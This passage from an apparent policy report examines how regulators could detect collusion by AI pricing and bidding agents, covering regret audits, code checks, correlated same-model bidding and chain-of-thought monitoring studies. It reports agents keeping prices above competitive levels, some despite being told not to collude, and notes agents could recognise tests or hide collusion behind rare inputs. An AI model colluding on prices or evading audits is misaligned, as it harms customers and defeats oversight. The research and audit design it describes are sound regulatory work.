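A seller can also pass by ignoring what it knows. If the cable shop charged $2.70 every day, its calibrated regret would be zero, because no other single price would have earned more. Customers on quiet days would buy nothing. The shop would make less than the $10 it earned by telling the days apart, so it has little reason to do this alone, but Hartline, Long and Zhang concede that sellers could keep prices high this way. They accept both loopholes because a regulator cannot read sellers' minds.

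The audit would fail some honest sellers. It assumes that the seller's cost stays the same, but a petrol station's wholesale price can change daily, and prices that were right on each day may not look right at any one cost. Dividing the log into periods with similar costs would help, though each period would contain fewer rounds. The audit can also fail firms that give up profit now to win customers, and firms whose algorithms are simply bad at pricing. Hartline and colleagues do not think failing firms with bad algorithms matters much, because good ones are easy to obtain, but that argument is less convincing for language models.

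### Reading the code, testing the agent or wrapping it

Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law prohibit pricing algorithms with certain properties, such as punishing a rival that cuts its price. A regulator could look for these properties by reading the code, which Hartline and colleagues call static checking, or by running the program on chosen inputs, which is dynamic testing.

Static checking works best on programs that follow written rules. A rule to charge 20 per cent less for a week if a rival undercuts the seller would be strong evidence of collusion. A regulator could also publish a formal specification of non-collusive behaviour and require each seller to submit a mathematical proof that its program meets it. But expert review is expensive and could expose trade secrets, and experts can learn little about how a neural network will price from reading its weights.

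Dynamic testing works on neural networks too, but it covers only the situations the tester thinks of. A pricing agent may take in dozens of changing inputs, such as stock levels, the weather and rivals' recent prices, and nobody can try every combination. Hartline and colleagues recall the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's warning that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. A firm could also hide collusion by making it occur only in response to an input the tester is unlikely to use.

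The wrapper that Chassang and Ortner propose avoids both problems, because nobody has to understand or simulate the agent. Besides correcting for calibrated regret, it tracks what the firm would have gained by following the agent's recommendation whenever the wrapper charged a different price. This makes the wrapper follow good advice almost all the time. The wrapper also has to try other prices occasionally, because the sales data only show what the firm earned at the prices it charged.

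If every seller runs a wrapper, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium. If only one does, a rival might still steer its prices upwards, as in the example Hartline and colleagues cite. The wrapper also relies on the firm's reported costs, so overstating them would raise the firm's prices and make those prices look justified in an audit.

| Route | What the authority needs | What it can learn or achieve | Main weakness |
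|---|---|---|---|
| Static check | Source code or weights | Whether the program contains a prohibited rule | Neural networks have no readable rules |
| Dynamic test | A working copy of the agent | How the agent responds in chosen situations | Most situations go untested, and the agent may recognise the test |
| Wrapper | A duty on firms to install it | Prices with little regret | Nobody knows how long it takes to work |
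| Data audit | Prices, sales and probabilities | Whether any plausible cost would justify the prices | Needs a great many rounds, and a range of costs that is not too wide |

Of the four, only the data audit judges what the seller did rather than what its program might do. Hartline and colleagues describe a seller who tosses a coin to decide whether to run a colluding algorithm or an honest one. If the coin picks the honest one, the seller passes, even if the auditor knows about the coin. They prove that no method based on market data alone could do otherwise, since the data come only from the algorithm that ran.

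### Regret as evidence in court

A seller that fails the audit has not necessarily broken American law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal statute against cartels, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Judge Richard Posner wrote that it "does not require sellers to compete", and the Supreme Court said in *Brooke Group* (1993) that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful. Plaintiffs may use circumstantial evidence to prove an agreement, but they need "plus factors", which are facts beyond similar prices that tend to rule out independent decisions.

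*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* applies a similar idea at the start of a case, when plaintiffs ask for access to a company's files. The court wanted to stop plaintiffs from suing merely to search those files. Plaintiffs need the sellers' logs to measure regret, so they would have to find other evidence of an agreement before they could use the audit. A government regulator with the power to demand the logs would not face this obstacle.

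Chassang and Ortner express the standards of proof at trial roughly as odds. In a civil case, guilt has to be more likely than not, or odds of at least 1 to 1, though they think antitrust courts in practice require something closer to 2 to 1. A criminal conviction requires about 10 to 1. Suppose a court believes that one firm in 20 in a market colludes, and that the audit fails 80 per cent of colluding firms and 4 per cent of honest ones (the numbers are invented). A failed audit multiplies the initial odds of 1 to 19 by 80 ÷ 4 = 20, so the odds of guilt become 20 to 19, which barely meets the ordinary civil standard.

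The calculation counts every kind of collusion as guilt. Like the test for missing bids, the audit cannot distinguish tacit collusion from an agreement, so a plaintiff who wants to show an agreement still needs the kind of evidence investigators have always looked for.

A shared supplier can provide evidence of an agreement between sellers. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain had sent film distributors a letter asking them all to restrict rival cinemas. The letter named every recipient, and the Supreme Court held that it was enough to establish a conspiracy that each distributor knew the others had been invited and went along with the plan. Plaintiffs might make the same argument about sellers who sign up to a pricing service knowing that their rivals use it. In 2024 the Department of Justice sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, alleging that landlords used it to share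 confidential information and align their rents.

Hartline and colleagues propose a rule that would not require an agreement between sellers. Sellers that use pricing algorithms would have to keep passing the audit, and failing it would itself be the violation. American lawyers call this a per se rule, under which certain conduct is illegal whatever its effects. San Francisco's ban on automated rent-setting, which Hartline and colleagues also class as a per se rule, is blunter because it excludes algorithms that would have lowered rents. The inquiry into the seller's costs would follow the rule of reason, the other main approach in antitrust law, in which a court weighs the circumstances. The proposal depends on the audit rarely failing honest firms, but with the present margin for error it would fail most of them because they have too little data.

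Judges would also have to trust the statistics. Chassang and Ortner quote Thomas Rosch, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, who thought that many economic analyses were too complex for courts to understand and that a company's own documents carried more weight. But they note that a regulator can avoid a trial by using a consent order, a settlement in which a firm accepts restrictions without admitting guilt. A firm that failed an audit might agree to install a wrapper. They also suggest that statistical evidence could frighten a cartel member into confessing before the others in exchange for leniency, which would give the regulator the documents it lacks.

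### What the British and French authorities wrote in 2026

The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), a blog post from March, explains that Britain's main prohibition on cartels covers agreements and "concerted practices", but that the Competition and Markets Authority can also open a market investigation. It can then remedy coordination without establishing whether the businesses reached any understanding. Evidence of regret would be more useful in such an investigation than in an American court, since nobody would have to show how the prices came about.

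The CMA thinks AI agents told to maximise profit could learn to coordinate without anyone intending it. It cites the experiments by Fish and colleagues but says researchers have reached no consensus. It is already screening markets for algorithmic collusion. Its leniency policy now covers firms that exchange sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and the CMA offers up to £250,000 to people who report illegal cartels.

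The post advises businesses to check the data and statistical methods behind their pricing tools. It says an ordinary audit may not be enough for tools based on language models, and suggests testing how a prompt's wording affects the results and explicitly instructing the model not to collude. The first suggestion fits the experiments, in which small changes to a prompt had large effects on prices. An instruction not to collude is easy to add, but it is weak evidence of the prices an agent will charge.

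France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, was less worried about the near future. Its opinion on AI agents, *Avis n° 26-A-05* (July 2026), reports that several companies had raised the risk of algorithmic collusion, which they thought would arise only if agents came to set prices for sellers and negotiate them for buyers. Sellers could then coordinate tacitly if there were few different agents. The opinion also says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had more than 84 per cent of the worldwide sector in May 2026, though that figure does not show how many merchants use their models to set prices.

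The Autorité de la concurrence concluded that agents could not yet form cartels because they could not negotiate or truly act on their own for a buyer. This is reasonable for shopping agents, which could not yet complete purchases in France. It is less reassuring about sellers, because their pricing software does not need to negotiate with anyone, and the German petrol stations' margins rose without any shopping agents.

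The authority recommended fully enforcing existing rules before writing new ones, and issuing guidelines if AI agents needed specific treatment. Neither it nor the CMA proposed requiring sellers to log the prices, sales and probabilities needed to audit regret.

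## Bidders built on the same model

The audit that Hartline and colleagues propose examines one seller at a time, so it can miss harm that arises only from the combination of several agents' decisions. Suppose two firms buy used machinery at auction through separate bidding agents, which have different instructions but run on the same language model. The firms have never spoken and the agents exchange no messages, but both agents read the same description of each lot and share the same habits, so they may tend to both overbid on some lots and both underbid on others. Xin Xu and colleagues argue in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that this correlation costs the seller money even if each agent's bids, taken alone, look like those of any competing bidder.

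### What the seller loses

In a first-price sale the seller receives the highest bid, so it earns more when the bidders disagree. The table shows six invented auctions. Agent A bids against either Agent B, which runs on a different model, or Agent C, which runs on the same model and happens to bid the same amount as Agent A every time.

| Auction | Agent A | Agent B | Winning bid, A against B | Agent C | Winning bid, A against C |
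|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $90 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | $90 | $110 | $110 | $90 | $90 |
| 3 | $110 | $100 | $110 | $110 | $110 |
| 4 | $90 | $90 | $90 | $90 | $90 |
| 5 | $110 | $100 | $110 | $110 | $110 |
| 6 | $100 | $110 | $110 | $100 | $100 |
| **Average** | **$100** | **$100** | **$105** | **$100** | **$100** |

Agents B and C make the same six bids in a different order. The seller earns $5 less per auction with C than with B because A and C bid low at the same time.

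The loss can be much larger if bids vary more. Suppose two bids are each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If they are independent, the highest bid averages 2/3. If they are always identical, it averages 1/2, so the seller loses a quarter of its revenue. In a procurement auction, where the lowest bid wins, the buyer would pay 1/2 on average instead of 1/3.

If one agent bids high whenever the other bids low, the highest bid averages 3/4 and the seller gains. In the seal-coating case, the suspicious residual correlation between two firms was also negative. But when firms take turns winning, they profit because the designated loser deliberately makes a bad bid. Agents that keep to their normal range of bids gain only by bidding alike.

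The seller's loss usually goes to the agents whose bids are correlated. Xu and colleagues simulated groups of two to five such agents facing up to six outsiders, and the group's profit rose in every case, although it won slightly less often. An outsider that always bids the same amount can reverse this. If it bids 0.9 against two agents who each value the item at 1, they beat it in 19 per cent of auctions when they bid independently, but in only 10 per cent when they bid identically. Identical bidding therefore cuts their joint profit by almost half and lets the outsider win more often.

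Correlated decisions do not harm every market. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated trading in a single asset and found that its price stayed closer to its true value as traders from one model family took a larger share of the market. However, these traders replaced ones who bought and sold at random, so the result is weak evidence on whether one family does better than several.

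### Why a test of one agent finds nothing

An auditor who looks only at Agent C's bids sees two of $90, two of $100 and two of $110, the same as Agent B's. A test based on one agent's bids cannot separate two groups of agents whose bids come from the same distribution. If it flags 5 per cent of honest agents, it also flags 5 per cent of the correlated ones, so its power equals its false-positive rate even when the correlation is perfect. More bids do not help, because they come from the same distribution.

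Xu and colleagues confirmed this by simulation. They tried six statistics that measured the spread of one agent's bids and their pattern over time. With up to 10,000 bids, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.55, which is little better than guessing. A test that compared two agents' bids in the same data caught every correlated pair.

The proof requires the shared influence on the agents to be independent from one auction to the next. If it lasts, for instance because a news story raises the model's estimates for a week, each agent's bids will run high for several auctions and then low, which an auditor can detect from that agent's record alone. In the simulations, when half of the shared influence carried over from one auction to the next, the correlation between the unexplained parts of an agent's successive bids was 0.40.

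Xu and colleagues are too sweeping when they write that every method they know of for detecting algorithmic collusion from data compares one agent's prices with a competitive benchmark. The forced-deviation trial that Calvano and colleagues ran on Q-learners records how one agent responds to another, although it would find no punishment here because the agents are not reacting to each other. The Japanese test for missing bids compares each bid with rival bids, and Xu and colleagues accept that their proof does not cover it. The average winning bid also changes, from $105 to $100 in the table. If an authority knew when firms had switched to the same model, it could compare winning bids before and after, as researchers did with German petrol stations.

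Calibrated regret, which measures what an agent could have earned by consistently changing its bids, does not expose the correlated agents either. Suppose two agents bid for items worth between $0 and $100 to each of them, with every value equally likely, and each agent knows only its own value. The competitive bid is half the item's value. For an item worth $80, a bid of $40 wins 80 per cent of the time and earns $32 on average. If a quirk of the model makes the agent bid $50 instead, it always wins but earns only $30, which is $2 less.

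If the rival has the same quirk and also bids $10 too much, its bids range from $10 to $60, and the agent's best response is $45, which earns $24.50 on average. The agent's $50 bid earns $24, so the quirk costs it only 50 cents. A shared mistake loses less money because the rival's bids have moved in the same direction. In one set of simulations, regret was about 0.0084 for independent agents and 0.0024 for strongly correlated ones, on a scale where items are worth up to 1. A regret audit strict enough to fail the correlated agents would therefore also fail the honest, independent ones.

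This result depends on honest agents making such mistakes. If their bids vary for good reasons the auditor cannot see, their regret may be close to zero, and the auditor could set a strict limit on regret that the correlated agents would fail. Xu and colleagues found lower regret among correlated agents in every simulation they ran, but have no general proof.

### Twenty models, three prompts each

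The theory matters only if agents on the same model bid alike. To test this, Xu and colleagues ran first-price auctions for invented trading orders with 20 language models from 19 developers. They gave each model three different prompts, as if three firms had deployed it, and had all 60 resulting agents bid on the same 200 orders. This gave 60 pairs of agents on the same model and 1,710 pairs on different models.

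Each order came with six facts, such as its size, its urgency and the number of competing bidders. All agents would be expected to respond to these, so the researchers calculated residual correlation, the measure Bajari and Ye used on road contracts, for three imaginary auditors. The weakest predicted each agent's bids from two of the facts, and the next used all six. The strictest also allowed for combinations of facts and non-proportional effects, and predicted each bid with a formula fitted to other bids.

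| Auditor | Correlation, same model | Correlation, different models |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts | +0.110 | +0.023 |
| Six facts | +0.059 | +0.000 |
| Six facts and their combinations | +0.053 | +0.0001 |

For the strictest auditor, the average correlation between agents on the same model has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.030 to 0.078, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Agents on different models were uncorrelated once the auditor took all six facts into account. The same-model correlation varied widely between developers, from +0.17 to −0.05.

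A correlation of 0.053 costs a seller very little. If two bids average $100, have a standard deviation of $10 and follow a bell curve, the seller receives $105.64 on average when they are independent and $105.49 when their correlation is 0.053, which is 15 cents less. Even at 0.17, the highest correlation for any developer, the seller loses about 50 cents. Xu and colleagues compare the harm from correlated bids with the price increases of 7 to 22 per cent in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, but that comparison uses much stronger correlations from a different market.

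The researchers also used mostly small or older models, such as Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Newer models may be more alike. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (Li and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) cites a study by Ross and others in which the decisions of more capable models were more correlated with one another.

### The auditor's formula decides how much correlation there is

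The three auditors measured different correlations in the same bids. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found this problem in studies of whether language models make the same mistakes. Correlations between models that seemed strong became much weaker, and sometimes slightly negative, when the researchers accounted for how hard each question was. The researchers also prove that a flexible enough formula can explain away any pattern of agreement.

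The formula can also hide correlation if the auditor has seen too few kinds of model. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models did not appear correlated, because the method treated the questions they all got wrong as hard. The correlation appeared when the researchers added other companies' models. Similarly, if every bidder in a market uses the same model and that model undervalues urgent orders, an auditor could conclude that urgent orders are worth less than they are.

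Studies of other tasks have found much higher correlations. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Xu and colleagues suggest that models agree on forecasts because the questions have right answers, while bidding leaves more room for individual strategy. The difference may also come from the method, since the bidding figure is calculated after subtracting the effects of the order's features.

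The agents' instructions also affect how closely their bids move together. In *Beyond Independent Values* (Sheng and Guo, 2026), language-model agents bid on behalf of brands for an advertising slot in a chatbot's answer. All the agents saw the same conversation and the same information about demand. The correlation between rival brands' bids was 0.78 when the prompts told the agents to judge the conversation and 0.06 when the prompts told them to calculate. The brands were not colluding in either case, so an auditor who could not see the information about demand might wrongly suspect the brands whose agents were told to judge.

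Agents on the same model may also find it hard to bid differently when that would pay. In the $80 example, an agent that knew its rival shared its quirk would earn more by bidding $45 than $50. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on open questions, such as naming a city, and rewarded them for giving a different answer from another player. Copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people and 8 per cent for pairs of different models. The models' written reasoning showed they understood they should choose something obscure.

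Some of this similarity seems to come from training. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after they were trained on people's preferences between answers. The correlation between copies' errors on a quiz rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one.

### Making agents more random

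Language models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of zero, a model almost always picks the most likely word. The randomness in one agent's bids is unrelated to that in another's, so a higher temperature should weaken the correlation between their bids. Xu and colleagues ran their experiment at five temperatures and propose that a regulator could control the setting.

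| Temperature | Correlation, same model (two facts) | Correlation, same model (strictest auditor) | 95% interval for the strictest auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | +0.147 | +0.070 | −0.025 to +0.154 |
| 0.3 | +0.110 | +0.053 | +0.030 to +0.078 |
| 0.6 | +0.066 | +0.009 | −0.025 to +0.031 |
| 1.0 | +0.028 | −0.008 | −0.032 to +0.014 |
| 1.4 | +0.028 | −0.004 | −0.024 to +0.015 |

For the strictest auditor, the interval excludes zero only at a temperature of 0.3, the setting behind the headline figure of 0.053. The evidence for a downward trend is stronger using every pair of agents than using only the five averages. Randomly reassigning the temperatures within each developer's results produced a trend as strong as the real one only 0.2 per cent of the time. A rank test on the five averages gives a p-value of 8.3 per cent, above the usual 5 per cent limit.

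Many firms may already use temperature settings at which the strictest auditor found no correlation. According to *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026), typical defaults range from 0.6 to 1.0. But a firm that wants its agent to bid predictably has reason to lower the temperature.

A rule requiring a higher temperature would make some agents perform worse. In the same study, six of 13 models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points of accuracy on a multiple-choice exam when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10. Begin and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the correlation between copies from 0.85 to 0.54 and lowered accuracy by only about two points. Raising it to 1.5 cut the correlation to 0.21, but accuracy fell by another seven points. Higher temperatures also make bids less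 precise. In Xu and colleagues' auctions, the spread of bids was 10.1 at the lowest temperature and 18.1 at the highest.

Some newer models no longer let users change the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user posted an error message from a model that accepts only the default value of 1. For such models, a regulator would have to approach the developer.

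### Honest pairs that already bid alike

An auditor who can see everyone's bids can compare them in pairs. If honest bidders were independent, the auditor would only need to watch enough auctions to detect a correlation. With a 5 per cent false-positive rate, an auditor watching one pair would have an even chance of detecting a correlation of 0.053 after about 1,400 auctions. The same chance of detecting half that correlation would take four times as many auctions.

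To see whether real bidders are independent, Xu and colleagues studied Ethereum, a public blockchain that records transactions in blocks. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*, describe how most of these blocks are made. Specialised companies called builders assemble transactions into a block and bid to have it added to the chain. Intermediaries called relays pass the highest bid to a proposer, who adds the block and receives the payment, so the proposer is the seller in a first-price auction. By December 2025, this system produced more than 92.5 per cent of Ethereum's blocks.

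The relays publish the bids, and each builder bids under a lasting identity, so outsiders can follow the same bidders through thousands of auctions. Xu and colleagues collected 77,684 bids by 39 builders over 24 days. In their data, public information left 44.5 per cent of the variation between builders' bids unexplained.

The remaining parts were highly correlated even between builders with no known reason to collude. To flag only 5 per cent of honest pairs, an auditor has to set the limit at the 95th percentile of their correlations. The table gives that limit, calculated from different amounts of data, for the 55 pairs of builders that had met in at least 3,000 auctions. The last column gives the limit the auditor would need if the bids were correlated only by chance.

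| Auctions used | Limit for the real pairs | Limit if the bids were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.910 | 0.153 |
| 300 | 0.902 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.898 | 0.050 |
| 3,000 | 0.893 | 0.028 |

More data removes accidental correlation, but the correlation between the builders' bids is real. However long an auditor watched, they could not distinguish a pair of agents with a correlation of 0.053 from these pairs.

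Much of the correlation comes from operators that bid under several names, which is legal and common. One operator ran six identities. Five pairs of identities, each pair run by a single operator, had correlations of up to 0.992 and almost never outbid each other, which would look like a conspiracy between rivals. After removing pairs known to share an operator, Xu and colleagues still needed a limit of 0.81. Also removing pairs that submitted their bids at the same moments lowered it to 0.50. That step assumes such pairs share equipment, so 0.50 is too low if some of them are genuine competitors.

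These limits are about six to nine times as high as sampling error requires, since a limit of 0.088 would have been enough to guard against chance across all the pairs in the data. The paper gives a figure of 20 to 32 times, but that assumes 20,000 shared auctions, far more than the data contain.

Builders can also bid alike because they know things the auditor does not. Zhang and colleagues found that 75 streams of transactions available to only some builders accounted for about 71 per cent of builders' trading revenue. Two builders that receive the same private stream will both raise their bids when it is valuable. A shared stream would then affect the test in the same way as the subcontractor shared by two honest road firms. Xu and colleagues subtracted the five strongest patterns common to all builders, but this lowered the limit only to 0.83 and made chance correlations larger.

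No one has checked that all the remaining pairs are honest. If some were colluding, their correlations would have raised the limit used to detect them.

With a limit this high, a group of bidders could cost proposers a lot without being flagged. Xu and colleagues estimate that five builders would take 4.6 per cent of proposers' revenue at a correlation of 0.50 and 10.6 per cent at 0.90, while two builders would take 0.5 and 0.9 per cent. A group that bid at the same moments would escape the lower limit, but an auditor would then take it for a single operator.

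These builders do not run language models. The experiment shows that agents on the same model can be correlated, and the Ethereum data show that a real market can hide correlation, but no single market has provided both kinds of evidence. Ren and colleagues found no study that measures how correlated language-model agents' positions are in live trading. The limit could be much lower in other markets. Two paving firms share fewer hidden influences than two builders pricing the same transactions every few seconds, and most pairs of seal-coating firms passed Bajari and Ye's test.

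### Counting independent decision-makers

Xu and colleagues could not tell a conspiracy from one operator with several names, so they propose asking how many independent decision-makers a market contains. An authority can then measure how concentrated the market is without accusing anyone of collusion.

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the bidders' market shares. If four bidders each have a quarter of the market, it is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If two of the four are the same company, the shares are a half, a quarter and a quarter, and the index rises to 0.375. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized bidders that would produce the same concentration.

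Xu and colleagues calculated the index for one day of Ethereum auctions, based on how often each bidder held the highest bid. They grouped the names in two ways, by labels based on public information about who operates which builder, and by clusters of names whose bids moved together.

| How they counted | Bidders | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each name separately | 40 | 0.0655 | 15.3 |
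| Grouped by operator labels | 23 | 0.2277 | 4.4 |
| Grouped by labels and clusters | 20 | 0.2782 | 3.6 |

Counting operators instead of names raises the index by 247.5 per cent, and adding the clusters brings the increase to 324.5 per cent. A market that seems to have 15 bidders of equal weight is about as concentrated as one with four.

The labels covered only 24 of the 48 builders active that day, because one of the two sources can identify a builder only after it has won a block. Coverage was lower in the 24-day data, at nine of the 39 builders, because the bids came from a small sample of auctions and the researchers could rarely match a winning block.

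High correlation is useful for linking names that have no label. It separated pairs with the same operator from other pairs with an AUROC of 0.951. At a limit of 0.80, it found 95.8 per cent of the known pairs and wrongly linked 5.4 per cent of the others. But the 24 known pairs came from only six operators, so the AUROC could plausibly be between 0.75 and 0.99. The method also made serious mistakes when used without labels. At a limit of 0.90, it split one operator's five names and merged two operators that together held 17.5 per cent of the highest bids. It raised the index by 42 to 143 per cent, depending on the limit and the amount of data required.

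An operator that wants to appear as several competitors could use separate equipment, bid at different times and add random amounts to its bids. The randomness would cost it money, since some bids would be too high and others too low to win.

Counting operators would not reveal that two firms use the same model. Their agents' bids, with a correlation of around 0.05, would fall far below the limit of 0.80, and the firms really are separate companies. Begin and colleagues suggest a way to count partly independent agents. If N agents have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth

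N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Ten copies with the correlation of 0.70 that they measured among quiz-answering agents count as 1.4. Ten bidders with a correlation of 0.053 would count as about 6.8. The formula describes how much is gained by averaging several agents' judgements, so it is only a rough guide to an auction, where the highest bid matters.

Begin and colleagues recommend that trading platforms monitor this number and consider making users disclose which models they use. A regulator might go further and try to keep rivals from relying on the same model. Mixing four model families lowered the correlation between quiz errors from 0.68 to 0.40. But agents built on different models can still coordinate on high prices. In Agrawal and colleagues' double auctions, groups of sellers on different models were sometimes at least as prone to collude as groups on one model. In *On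 the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, mixing larger and smaller models made high prices more stable, because one agent led and the others followed.

A list of the models in use may also be a poor guide to which are most active in the market. Li and Bandyopadhyay simulated a stock market with five agents from each of three model families. When a company announced layoffs in plain factual terms, Mistral's agents placed 17.5 per cent of the orders. With the same mix of models, they placed 57.4 per cent when the announcement included an explanation.

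## Reading the stated reasoning of pricing agents

When two sellers both charge $1.80 in a market where competition would bring the price down to $1.47, an investigator cannot tell from the prices alone whether they are colluding or just bad at pricing. If language models set the prices, an investigator with access to the firms' logs can also read the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. An agent may write out its reasons for every price, while investigators of human cartels have to piece together motives from emails and confessions. The text helps only if it matches what drives the prices and if a reader can recognise collusion in it.

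### Comparing the reasons with the prices

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested how well the reasoning of nine language models matched their pricing. Copies of one model ran all the sellers, either two or three, in the market that Calvano and colleagues designed. In each of 300 rounds, every agent saw the previous prices and its total profit, reasoned step by step and chose a price.

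Lee and Park call an agent's reasoning structurally faithful when the causes it names are the ones that show up in the numbers. In the markets with two sellers, a separate language model read the reasoning and listed every claim that one thing affects another. If an agent wrote that a rival's price cut would reduce its sales, the model recorded a link from the rival's price to the agent's sales. Lee and Park kept the links that appeared in at least five of the 300 rounds. They then used two statistical methods to find links in the numbers. One method checks, for example, whether the rival's recent prices help predict the agent's next price when the agent's own past prices are already known.

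The comparison covers the four quantities that every model mentioned: the agent's price, sales and profit, and the rival's price. Suppose three links appear in the reasoning and three in the numbers, and two of these appear in both. There are then four distinct links in total, so the overlap is two divided by four, or 0.5. If the reasoning and the numbers agree on which way the effect runs in only one of the two shared links, the direction score is also 0.5.

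Intent faithfulness means that an agent's stated aim matches its conduct. Lee and Park used key words to class each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They classed the price as competitive if it was clearly below the rival's previous price, cooperative if it was clearly above, and neutral otherwise. Let s be the share of rounds in a class according to the text, b the share according to the prices, and m the average of the two. The intent gap, added up over the three classes, is

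½ × Σ s × log₂(s ÷ m) + ½ × Σ b × log₂(b ÷ m).

The gap between an agent's text and its prices is 0 if both have the same share of rounds in each class, and 1 if they have no class in common. An agent that always writes neutrally, but undercuts its rival in half the rounds and matches it in the rest, has a gap of 0.31.

The table gives each model's collusion index, along with the faithfulness figures from the markets with two sellers.

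| Model | Index, two sellers | Index, three sellers | Overlap | Direction | Intent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.14 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.69 | −0.55 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −1.29 | −0.68 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
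| Gemma 9B | −1.38 | not tested | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.66 | −0.59 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.90 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.35 |

The indices for two sellers are lower than the published ones because Lee and Park used the wrong competitive and monopoly profits. They took these to be 0.183 and 0.316 per customer, but the demand formula gives 0.223 and 0.338. On their scale, perfect competition would have scored 0.30 instead of 0. Correcting both profits lowers GPT-5's index from 0.56 to 0.30.

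The links GPT-5 described in its reasoning were almost the same as those found in the numbers, yet its profits stayed above the competitive level with both two and three sellers. Faithful reasoning therefore does not guarantee competitive prices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 profited most from high prices, though its reasoning matched the numbers less well than most models' did. Across the nine models, the correlation between collusion and structural faithfulness was −0.30. With so few models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.7 would be statistically significant, so the study cannot show that the two are unrelated.

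A high structural score is also easier to get than it sounds. The four quantities form six pairs, and the market's arithmetic connects five of them, because sales depend on the two prices, and profit depends on price and sales. A model with basic economic knowledge will include those links in its reasoning whatever its strategy. Only the link between the two prices depends entirely on how the agents react to each other. When Lee and Park kept only the links that appeared in at least 30 per cent of rounds, GPT-5's overlap fell to 0.59.

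With three sellers, the paper compares the rivals that each agent mentioned with the rivals whose prices helped to predict that agent's price. The scores are hard to interpret. For example, all six links matched in one GPT-5 run, which should give a score of 1, but the paper reports 0.68.

The intent gap has a different weakness. Two agents that both hold the monopoly price count as neutral, because neither is above or below the other, even though this is the most successful collusion possible. A low gap could therefore come from neutral text and equal prices. Lee and Park interpret the low gaps of the two Claude models as cooperative aims that the agents stated openly and acted on. They add that a regulator could identify the coordination from those models' reasoning alone, which conflicts with the claim in their paper's subtitle that monitoring the chain of thought "cannot detect" collusion.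 They measured whether the text agreed with the prices, but did not ask anyone to pick out the colluding agents by reading the text.

### Agents told not to collude

Riemer, Tosato and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, had other language models judge the agents' stated reasoning. Their sellers ran on a small model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger reasoning model, R1. Two copies competed for 300 periods in the same market, starting within five cents of the competitive price, and they ran each prompt 20 times. They also tried some of the prompts on GPT-5.4.

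| Prompt | DeepSeek price | DeepSeek index | GPT-5.4 price | GPT-5.4 index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 | $1.55 | 0.20 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 | $1.47 | 0.00 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | $2.07 | 0.01 | $1.47 | 0.00 |
| Maximise profit by colluding | $1.78 | 0.61 | not tested | not tested |

The table supports a weaker conclusion than Riemer and colleagues' claim that reasoning agents are inclined to collude whatever their prompts. The small model charged more but earned less when its prompt told it to avoid collusion, and the uncertainty range for its index included 0. It also priced badly as the only seller, when it had nobody to collude with. It charged $2.14 on average and earned 72 per cent of the maximum profit, less than the 88 per cent it earned when its prompt asked for the highest possible sales. Customers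 overpay whether the cause is collusion or poor judgement, but if it is poor judgement, the reasoning contains no collusive plan to find. GPT-5.4 obeyed the instruction to avoid collusion and charged the competitive price.

To test what the reasoning reveals, the researchers changed the small model's behaviour by altering its internal activations. They replayed ten runs from every period to find which decisions increased or reduced collusion over the next ten periods. For the 50 strongest cases of each, they averaged the model's activations while it reasoned, then subtracted one average from the other. Adding this difference to the activations as the model wrote raised prices, and subtracting it lowered them. Seven language models then read the reasoning and estimated whether the agent was colluding. The table gives results for three of these judges.

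| Push | Price | Collusion index | Small model's probability of collusion | Llama 3.3 70B's score (1–10) | GPT-OSS-120B's score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards competition | $1.49 | 0.01 | 32% | 7.6 | 4.7 |
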